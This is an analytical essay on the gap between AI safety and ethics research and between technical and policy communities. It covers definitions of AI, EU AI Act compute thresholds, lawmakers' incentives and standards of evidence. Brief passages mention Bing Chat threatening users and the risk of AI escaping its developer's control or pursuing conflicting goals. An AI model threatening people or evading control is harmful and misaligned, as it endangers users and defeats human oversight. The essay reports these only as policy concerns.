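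The study's biggest limitation for AI governance is its choice of conferences. All twelve are mainly computing conferences, and it includes no law reviews or policy journals. If a computer scientist and a law professor write an article for a law review, their collaboration doesn't appear. The study also measures a divide between safety and ethics research, which is different from the divide between technical and policy people because engineers and lawyers both work in each area.

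### What the papers discuss

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of papers instead of their authors. They took 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from laboratories that Roytburg and Miller excluded. A language model scored how much each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. It classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", and only 59 both discussed the other field seriously and combined the two fields' concerns.

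The label "disengagement" is harsher than the evidence supports. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score shows only that a paper didn't discuss them. Someone writing about errors in noisy data may have had no reason to discuss them. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers' ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings.

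Of the study's 59 bridging papers, 31% dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. No bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, but 20% of the disengaged papers did. People from the two fields work together on whose values an AI system should follow, and much less on engineering. They could share some technical work, since both fields study how to explain a model's decisions and whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether the tension between the fields comes partly from their different mixes of disciplines, and not only from disagreement about values.

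### What safety and ethics researchers disagree about

Roytburg and Miller describe an objection from each side. Critics of AI safety share the *Nature* editorial's worry about distraction from present harms, and Roytburg and Miller say this worry is about money and talent as well as attention. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists reasons why companies might welcome talk of extinction: it makes their products sound powerful, gives their executives influence over regulation, and lets them call for rules that wouldn't apply to less advanced systems.

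Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analyse the argument as philosophers do, by writing out its premises and questioning each one. They ask whether talk of extinction caused the enthusiasm for AI or investors would have been just as keen without it, and, if it did, whether more enthusiasm means less attention to current harms. They also point out that regulating current harms may reduce extreme risks, in which case the two concerns need not compete.

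Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, they lowered participants' ratings of the impact of immediate harms by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, but this effect just missed statistical significance after correction, and a larger experiment did not reproduce it.

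This is good evidence about members of the public who have just read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey participant can worry about extinction without worrying less about unfair hiring, but a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to both problems. Testing the claim properly would require tracking institutions' budgets and staff.

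AI ethics, in turn, faces the objection that its criticism is hard to act on. An engineer who hears that hiring software should be "just" doesn't know what to change in the code. But ethics researchers have also produced practical tools such as model cards, which are standard summaries of what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Some of their recommendations are meant for legislators rather than engineers, and laws such as the EU's ban on social scoring don't require new algorithms.

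New York's law shows what can go wrong when legislators turn such criticism into something measurable. The impact ratio is easy to calculate, but the audits don't have to cover disability or age, and the ratio doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees. The objection applies fairly to some calls for justice, but it doesn't show that engineers should decide which criticisms count.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

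Safety and ethics researchers might not need to settle this dispute before working together. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without resolving their disagreement about the reasons for it. Stix and Maas think this is appropriate when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent.

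One of their examples for AI is a norm that researchers should take precautions before publishing work that others could misuse. A researcher concerned with present harms might support the norm because criminals could use the work to exploit vulnerable people. Someone concerned with the long term might support it because open publication could one day spread dangerous abilities. The two can support the same norm without agreeing on which concern is more realistic.

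Stix and Maas argue from historical cases that divided experts have less influence. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between two leading figures in nanotechnology reduced the field to a caricature. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on shared standards for genetic engineering, and many people regard the meeting as a landmark. Such cases make the argument plausible, but Stix and Maas discuss only three, and the fields differed in many ways besides how united their experts were.

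They also raise objections to their own proposal. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also come too early and cut off a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Their most practical worry is that people may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI", which hides the disagreement without producing action.

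If both camps campaigned for compulsory outside audits of AI, they would disagree once someone had to write the law. One camp would want auditors to check hiring and benefits software for discrimination, the other would want them to test the largest models for hacking ability, and there wouldn't be enough auditors for both. Stix and Maas recommend tying agreements to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. That would reveal this disagreement early but also make agreement harder, because the choice of tests depends on which harms people fear most.

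## Do technical and policy people mean the same things by the same words?

Engineers and lawyers each give words such as "safety" and "risk" a fairly definite meaning, and they may not notice that the meanings differ. These words can therefore mislead people more easily than a phrase such as "responsible AI", which is obviously vague. The two communities have also disagreed about what "AI" means.

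### Definitions of AI in 2019

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared the definitions that AI researchers preferred with those in policy documents. It sorted them using a scheme from a well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The scheme classifies definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they compare a machine with people or with an ideal, such as the rules of logic or success at a set task.

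| Type | Example, in short | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | Making computers do things that take intelligence when people do them | Alan Turing Institute |
| Human thought | Machines imitating the processes of human intelligence | Deutsche Telekom |
| Ideal behaviour | Systems that analyse their surroundings and act to achieve goals | European Commission |
| Ideal thought | Computer programming that learns and adapts | Google |

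Krafft and colleagues ran two surveys, in May and July 2019. Of the 98 researchers in the first, only 18 wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions were of the ideal types. In the second, 86 researchers chose between the four examples, and 65% picked one of the ideal ones. They also repeated the surveys with 108 and 44 researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts.

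Policy documents, by contrast, tended to define AI by comparing it with people. Krafft and colleagues examined 40 documents that governments, companies and non-profits had published between 2017 and 2019, and 57% of the definitions they found made this comparison. Fifteen of the documents recommended policies for AI without defining it.

In the first survey, 80% of the researchers agreed that cameras that read number plates use AI, and 74% agreed about software that compares faces with police booking photographs. Earlier research had found that city officials did not think of either as AI. If a city ordered its departments to list their AI systems, the police might leave out both in good faith.

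The study is a useful record of 2019, but it has weaknesses. Eighteen definitions is a very small sample, and the two people who classified them initially agreed on only 56%. Some of the documents came from companies and campaigners, so they are indirect evidence of what legislators thought. A simpler check, which counted definitions containing the word "human", found it in 28% of those from researchers and 62% of those from documents. But the definition that Krafft and colleagues recommend contains "human-defined objectives", so this check would have counted it as a comparison with people.

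They worried that defining AI by comparison with people would lead regulators to concentrate on hypothetical machines and neglect software already in use. They did not test whether documents with such definitions neglected that software. The worry has also dated since 2019, because chatbots now do many things that take intelligence when people do them, so these definitions cover ordinary products.

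### What has changed since

The definition they recommended came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its 2019 version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar definition, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 3*. Under that definition, an AI system has some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

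Neither definition depends on whether the machine resembles a person. The key word in the European one is "infers", which excludes ordinary software that only follows rules people wrote. Under this definition, a camera that works out a number plate from a blurred image is AI, but a car park barrier that opens at eight every morning is not. European law has therefore adopted the kind of definition that most researchers preferred in 2019.

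The definition still leaves difficult cases. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying it mechanically and call for assessing each system's characteristics. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Many US state governments are still at an earlier stage. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from the 18 state AI committees that had published one. Some reports did not define AI, and Oregon's committee existed partly to produce a definition. Illinois described generative AI as systems that "simulate human-produced content", which again compares machines with people.

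The reports' recommendations also used terms like "high-risk", "misuse" and "transparency", often without explaining how to recognize them. One report urged its state to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI", which gives the person drafting the bill almost no guidance. Colorado's committee recognized the problem and asked for a more specific account of which "consequential decisions" the state's law covered. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that loose definitions often led to recommendations for more discussion, data or committees.

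That may be too harsh, since committees with little technical expertise have good reason to study a subject before anyone drafts a law. The researchers also kept their own definition of AI deliberately broad, and they note that their field, human–computer interaction, has no standard definition of AI policy.

They then compared the risks in the state reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from 65 research documents.

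| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance for different groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

This is nearly the opposite of what Krafft and colleagues feared. The state committees often had loose definitions, or none, but they concentrated on present harms and ignored machines with goals of their own, so a poor definition doesn't necessarily make officials think about the distant future. The comparison is rough because the repository's documents were written to classify risks, while some state reports were only five pages long.

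### Safety

AI safety researchers call a model safe if it won't cause serious harm, either by helping someone who wants to do harm or by escaping its developer's control. European product law uses "safety" to mean protecting people's health and property from faulty products. A European Commission page on general-purpose models lists risks to "fundamental rights and safety" separately from risks of losing control over the model. Many safety researchers would regard loss of control as the central safety problem.

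The EU amended the AI Act's definition of "safety component" in July 2026. The definition matters because AI that is a safety component of certain products, such as lifts and toys, will have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, but includes AI whose failure could endanger people.

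In a lift, software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times would not be unless its failure could hurt somebody. The legal answer depends on what the software does in the lift, not on the accuracy and resistance to tampering that an engineer might test.

### Transparency

Machine-learning researchers often use "transparency" to mean being able to see how a model reaches its outputs, which they also call interpretability. The "transparency obligations" in Article 50 of the AI Act are duties to tell people about the use of AI, which a company could meet even if nobody understood how its model works. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* lists these duties as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, marking synthetic content, disclosing deepfakes, and informing people when a system is reading their emotions or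 sorting them by physical traits.

The Act also uses "transparent" in a sense closer to the engineers'. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. An employer could meet a duty to disclose that software ranks applicants without being able to explain a particular applicant's rank.

This distinction matters for the state reports, half of which listed a lack of transparency or interpretability as a risk. Many argued that more transparency could help reduce bias, but a notice telling users they are talking to an AI would not do that. Finding out why a hiring model rejects more women would require access to its data, results or internal workings. Texas's committee proposed "transparency standards" for high-risk AI in private companies. A lawyer could carry that out with a notice, while an engineer might start research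 into how the systems work.

### Risk

In machine learning, "risk" can mean a model's average error. If $L$ measures how bad each mistake is, the risk is the expected value of $L$ over the cases the model will be used on. A model that predicts house prices has a risk in this sense, even if its mistakes never hurt anyone.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety engineers use much the same definition. Lawyers and engineers can still disagree about the legal categories that use the word. A "high-risk" system is usually one whose purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit and policing. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities" or the Commission decides it is equivalent to models that do.

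Suppose a model gives useful help with one in every 100 requests to plan a cyberattack, and its developer adds a filter that reduces this to one in 10,000. An engineer could fairly report that the risk has fallen by 99%. But according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can't use such measures to argue that its model has no systemic risk. The filter instead counts towards the developer's duty to reduce the risk.

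The model should stay in the category even after the developer adds a filter, though the engineer may find this perverse. Otherwise, the developer would no longer have a legal duty to maintain the filter.

### Turning "high-impact capabilities" into a number

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Nobody can test a model for this before it exists, and the result may change whenever a competitor releases a better one. The Act therefore presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Like the watermarking rules, this threshold operationalises a concept, and it has the advantage that companies can calculate whether a model exceeds it.

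The earlier formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives the approximate number of operations needed to train many language models. For each training token, the model makes a forward pass to predict the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then makes a backward pass to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more, for a total of six. The Commission recommends the formula for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

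| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | $1.01 \times 10^{25}$ | Just |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes |

The last row roughly matches Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Austria's regulator gives a figure of about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for that model, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German article on the rules. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on both its size and its training data, so the smaller model crosses it too if its developer trains it for long enough.

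A company can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assumes that chips achieve half their peak. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach $10^{25}$ operations in about 23 days.

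#### Why lawmakers wanted something they could count

A developer has to reserve its chips before training starts, so it can estimate the total compute in advance. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold, which may be months before anyone can test the model. The calculation also takes little work, and people who use the same figures will get the same answer, which may not be true of teams testing a model's capabilities.

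*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035* is a response to the Commission's 2025 consultation, published in the German parliament's lobbying register. It argues that testing capabilities is the best way to assess a model, but accepts that counting operations could provide "important legal certainty" in the near term.

The count is approximate. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so a company that honestly reports $9 \times 10^{24}$ might have used $1.17 \times 10^{25}$. The company must also decide what to include. Under the guidelines, it should count the computing power used to generate private training data, even data it later threw away, but it can leave out tests of the finished model and failed experiments.

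#### What the number misses

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. A developer with better algorithms or cleaner data can build a stronger model with the same number of operations. A developer can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The guidelines let the developer leave out the operations that trained the large model, so the small model can gain some of the large model's abilities and stay below the threshold. The number also doesn't cover the computing power a model uses after training.

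The threshold can also cover models that matter less. A model that used $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations might have been among the best in 2023, but it is unlikely to match the most advanced models of late 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

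Whether the number is out of date depends on what the law is for. If it should cover only the leading models, as its definition suggests, the threshold ought to rise as those models improve. But a model that could help criminals attack a hospital in 2023 may still be able to help them now, even if competitors have built better ones. People who want the law to cover any model that dangerous have a reason to leave the threshold where it is, or even lower it as algorithms improve.

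California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, so the 405-billion-parameter model in the table is above the European threshold but well below the Californian one.

#### How the rule can change

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, still gives the threshold as $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does so through a delegated act, which it adopts under powers in the original law and which the European Parliament or the member states can block. It can add benchmarks in the same way, so a future rule could combine a count of operations with a test of capabilities.

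The Commission can also correct the result for a single model. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't have high-impact capabilities, for example by supplying benchmark results. The developer has to provide the evidence and must obey the rules while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The threshold is therefore a starting point, but these procedures depend on the Commission having staff who can judge the evidence.

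A lower threshold shows how quickly a number can change when it isn't in the law itself. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it used more than $10^{23}$ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft had proposed $10^{22}$, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure tenfold in less than three months, after deciding that some of the small models it had used as examples were academic or non-profit research projects that the Act wasn't meant to cover.

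### When vague words are useful

Not every important word needs a numerical definition. Krafft and colleagues quote the view that the lack of an agreed definition of AI "probably has helped the field to grow, blossom, and advance". Researchers could work on logic, robots or neural networks without first agreeing on which of them was really AI.

Vagueness helps legislators for a similar reason. Governments that disagree about which AI risks are most serious may still vote for duties to reduce "systemic risk", much as Stix and Maas suggest that people can support one measure for different reasons. Vague terms also stay accurate for longer as the technology changes. "Most advanced models" describes the leading models of 2026 as well as it did those of 2023, but the number used to identify such models has become outdated.

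Precise terms can also be easier to evade, as New York's narrow definition of hiring software showed.

The problem with a vague term is that somebody has to decide later what it means. In the EU, the Commission publishes its interpretation and the Court of Justice can overrule it, though companies may have to comply for years before a case reaches the court. Sometimes nobody decides until something has gone wrong. For example, California officials had to judge after the attack on Hugging Face whether it showed a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe. The state committees' term "misuse" is even worse, because it appears in a recommendation, which gives nobody the authority to define it.

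One sensible arrangement is to put the broad aim in the law and the numerical threshold in a document that officials can revise. The AI Act does this only partly, since its $10^{25}$ threshold is in the law but the Commission can change it. Revising the threshold faster would make it more accurate but harder to plan around. A developer that reserves its chips months in advance wants to know which rules will apply when training ends.

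## Why do timing, incentives and standards of evidence divide the two communities?

Even when a researcher and an official mean the same thing by "risk", they can be of little use to each other, because the researcher wants another year to finish a study and the official needs advice before next week's vote. The best-known account of this problem is the "two-communities" theory, which the social scientist Nathan Caplan proposed in 1979 to explain why governments made so little use of social science. He argued that researchers and policymakers have different values, languages and rewards. He described policymakers as "action-oriented, practical persons concerned with obvious and immediate issues", and social scientists as people who care about pure science and esoteric questions. If he was right, producing more research will do little to improve policy.

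The main criticism is that neither community is uniform. Newman, Cherney and Head, in *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, surveyed 2,084 Australian public servants between 2011 and 2013 and interviewed 126. More than 60% had drawn on academic research in something they wrote, but only 28% said they always or usually adapted it to inform policy. Some officials used research often and others hardly at all, so Newman and colleagues describe a spectrum instead of two camps. They also object to grouping politicians with officials, because politicians need votes while officials need promotion.

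The survey wasn't a random sample, since managers often chose who received it, and it didn't cover politicians or academics. Its results are stronger evidence against the idea of two separate camps than against the idea of different incentives. On average, respondents agreed that budgets drive policy and that urgent daily business comes before long-term thinking, which is roughly what Caplan would have expected.

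Both points apply to AI, where the camps overlap but the pressures on a person still depend on the job they are doing.

### Models, papers and laws move at different speeds

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in early 2021, about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU adopted it in 2024 and has since postponed some of the law's most important duties. Some won't apply until August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when Parliament adopted the law, it "couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do", according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express (September 2026).

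Academic research can be almost as slow. In late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed American state legislators about AI for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). The journal received the article in January 2025 and published it a year later, when the answers, which predated ChatGPT, were four years old. Computer scientists avoid much of this delay by posting papers online before peer review, but then officials with no technical training have to decide whether an unreviewed paper is any good.

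Legislators can write a bill quickly when they want to. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding software flaws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, read the news and walked across the House floor that day to talk to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI. They soon drafted a bill to require safety tests. In June they released a framework for frontier models of nearly 270 pages, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026).

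By late September, no vote on the bill was in sight, and the legislative calendar was only part of the reason. Trahan said that some members wanted to leave such a technical subject until after the November elections, and that others didn't want to restrict an industry President Trump wanted to keep free of regulation. Companies were also lobbying hard, and members were arguing over details.

Some of the slowness in lawmaking is also deliberate. A bad law may last for decades, whereas a company can replace a bad model within weeks, and hearings give the people a law would affect a chance to object.

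### What each career rewards

This table simplifies the incentives in four jobs.

| Job | What usually advances the career | Deadline that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| University researcher | New findings in respected journals or conferences | The next submission date |
| Company researcher | Better models and products | The next release |
| Official | Dependable advice and few embarrassments | The minister's decision |
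| Legislator | Re-election | The next vote or election |

A safety researcher who spends six months explaining known results to a parliamentary committee may do more good than by writing another paper, but universities seldom promote people for that work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The papers stressed performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. This is good evidence of what the field rewarded at the time, though not of what its members privately cared about.

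Policymakers often ask questions too broad for a researcher to answer. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him knowing only that "my boss wants to do something on AI". A researcher would want months to narrow that down before starting work, but the staff member may have only a week.

### Legislatures have few technical staff

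In the first half of 2026, legislators in 48 American states introduced 1,346 bills on AI, according to Transformer. That is an average of 28 per state.

Congress used to get technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Over 23 years, the office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee leaders, and a bipartisan board of legislators approved the reports. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s as part of a Republican campaign for smaller government. Since 2019, a team at the Government Accountability Office has done some of the same work, growing from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls that team "better than nothing". Germany kept its equivalent office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared.

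Staff also have limited experience of the technology. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most* (2026) reported in September that Senate staff could use three chatbots but none of the agents at the centre of the debate, such as OpenAI's Codex. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told NPR that security is often a pretext for such limits, but the Senate holds confidential data, and after the attack on Hugging Face it is hard to call caution about agents unreasonable. Still, people who have only used a chatbot may find it hard to picture what an agent can do.

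A hearing in June showed how this can mislead lawmakers. The Congressional Research Service had tested six models over two years on summaries of about 1,000 bills, and less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). The service's director asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and AI developers. The lawmakers were "stunned", and one concluded that they shouldn't have a false sense of security about AI's accuracy. That was sensible, but the result depended on which models the service used and how, and some of the tests may have been nearly two years old. A committee with its own technical staff could have asked about these details.

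The EU has a similar shortage. The Indian Express reported that the European Commission's AI safety unit had only about 40 people. A panel of 60 scientists who advise on frontier models took up its role only in June 2026, almost two years after the AI Act became law.

### Companies know more and pay more

Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in the United States in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million, according to Transformer. That $48.5 million is slightly more than the annual cost of the Office of Technology Assessment when it closed, about $45 million in today's money. Some of the lobbying concerned subjects other than AI, and spending doesn't measure influence. But Transformer also found that company briefings were filling the gap in Congress's own expertise, and such briefings naturally favour the company's interests.

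Even without lobbying, companies would have an advantage because they have information nobody else can get. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, as Casper and colleagues point out. A report would have helped researchers but embarrassed the company.

Even a regulator with the power to demand documents sometimes can't get the information, because nobody wrote it down. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies about engineers who describe a design fault in an email, because an opposing lawyer could use the email in court.

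Differences in pay also limit independent advice. The people best able to question a company's account of its models could usually earn much more working for that company, and Congress can't match the salaries and shares it offers. Those who join gain access to the information but lose their independence, and the rest have to judge the newest models from outside. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which has many of the best experts on chips but also makes money from selling them, so its advice on export controls is hard to take at face value. Britain has partly addressed the problem by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay.

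A company can benefit from its advantage without lying. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to American regulators, discusses "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulatory decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they provide. Suppose a developer sends 2,000 pages of accurate test results to an office with two technical staff, a week before a deadline. The staff don't have time to review all the results, so they have to rely on the developer's summary or miss the deadline.

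Company experts may still be right. Often they are the only people who know the answer, and a regulator who ignored them would make worse rules. Kosar suggests having somebody on hand who can help legislators understand "what they're not being told".

### How much evidence should lawmakers wait for?

Requiring governments to have strong evidence before they act gives companies a great deal of power if companies hold most of the evidence. This is the main issue in a dispute that began in 2024 with California's SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill, saying there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Governor Newsom also appealed to evidence and science when he vetoed it. The same year, 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, published an essay arguing that governments should require a high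 standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that this standard would systematically neglect some risks. It is easier to measure whether a chatbot insults a group of people than whether it subtly associates them with worse jobs. A system can also work well until it fails disastrously, like the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded. They also compared calls for more evidence about AI with tobacco companies' efforts to delay regulation. A former head of research at British American Tobacco later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

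The comparison with tobacco is less damaging than it looks. By 1964, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the companies were denying evidence that already existed. The evidence that AI could escape human control is much less complete, so an honest person in 2024 could have correctly called it inconclusive, even though tobacco lobbyists had used the same words.

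Casper and colleagues also found that five of the essay's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, hadn't disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The essay later gained a general notice that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the essay's argument should be judged on its merits.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, of which Britain, Canada and the United States each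 had only one fully in place in February 2025, a government AI institute.

Bommasani and 19 co-authors made a similar argument when they returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025. They said that policy should rest on evidence and also help to generate it. They wanted governments to encourage tests before release, make major companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues count modelling and prediction as evidence, as well as harm already observed.

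Both groups want governments to collect more evidence now, and they agree on most of the methods. They differ more over what evidence should count before governments take stronger measures. Bommasani's group emphasizes marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This is reasonable to measure, because a chatbot that only repeats what is in a library book adds little danger. Casper and colleagues worry about people such as the investor Martin Casado, who wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood AI's marginal risks.

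They also disagree somewhat about training compute. Bommasani's group warns against using it alone to decide which developers have duties. Casper and colleagues agree that it is a poor measure of danger but consider it good enough for process rules, where a mistake usually leads to unnecessary paperwork.

### When does it pay to act?

A simple calculation shows why no single standard of evidence suits every decision. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and halves a harm of 200, in millions of dollars or any other unit. If the chance of the harm is $p$, the expected loss is $200p$ without the measure and $10 + 100p$ with it. These are equal when

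$$200p = 10 + 100p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.1$$

The measure is therefore worth taking if the chance of harm is above 10%, even though the harm may well never happen. If one adviser puts the chance at 30% and another at 80%, the government should act either way, so it doesn't need to resolve their disagreement. It does need better evidence if their estimates are 5% and 30%, because only one of them is above 10%.

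Now suppose the chance of harm is 30%, and a study will show within a year whether the harm is coming. A government that waits for the result will pay for the measure only if the measure is needed.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.3 × 200 | 60 |
| Act now | 10 + 0.3 × 100 | 40 |
| Wait for the study, then halve the harm if it is coming | 0.3 × (10 + 100) | 33 |
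| Wait for the study, but too late to reduce the harm | 0.3 × 200 | 60 |

Waiting is better if the government can still prevent or repair the damage after the study. Biased hiring software partly fits this case, because employers can stop using it and reconsider the people it rejected. Acting now is better if the harm is irreversible and could come before the study is finished, as when a developer is about to publish a dangerous model for download. If the government doesn't know which situation it is in, it should act now if a coming harm has more than about a 26% chance of arriving before the study is finished.

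The comparison also depends on whether the government can undo the measure. If it could repeal it after a reassuring study and save 6 of the 10, the expected loss from acting now would fall from 40 to 35.8, close to the result of waiting. This supports Bommasani's group on one point, since strong evidence matters most for policies that are hard to reverse.

In the same example, a study that arrives in time lowers the government's expected loss from 40 to 33, so the government should pay up to 7 for it. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making developers register large models "practically negligible". That seems right for filling in a form, but it is less obvious for all 15 of their measures together, which include independent risk assessments. Even a low-cost reporting rule is worthless if it produces only vague documents.

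The calculation is less helpful when the possible harm is enormous. If the harm were a million instead of 200, the measure would be worthwhile at any chance above 1 in 50,000. Nobody can distinguish that from 1 in 5 million, so the same reasoning could justify almost any measure against almost any imaginable disaster. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI aren't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them.

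*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers a way to set the standard of evidence without a precise probability. Assessors could still disagree about how much evidence to require, but they would have to justify their positions openly by considering how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether it could be reversed and what the alternatives are.

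Finally, the answer depends on who bears the cost and the harm. Suppose a measure would cost the developer 10 and prevent a harm of 100, of which the developer would bear only a fifth. For the developer, the measure would be worth taking only if the chance of harm were above 50%. A government that counted everyone's losses would want it taken at any chance above 10%. The developer and the government could therefore want different laws even if they agreed on every fact and definition.

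### Do they understand each other and simply disagree?

If many real disputes are like that last example, explaining each community to the other won't settle them. Two studies help test this, though neither directly compares technical people with policy people.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks between 2018 and March 2026. It uses language models to break each argument into premises and compare optimists with pessimists. It classifies their disagreements as being about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values, and looks for the root ones, which would remain even if the others were resolved.

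On human extinction, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts and 11% about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and about whether people could recover from a failure. On jobs, 48% of the root disagreements were about forecasts and 7% about values.

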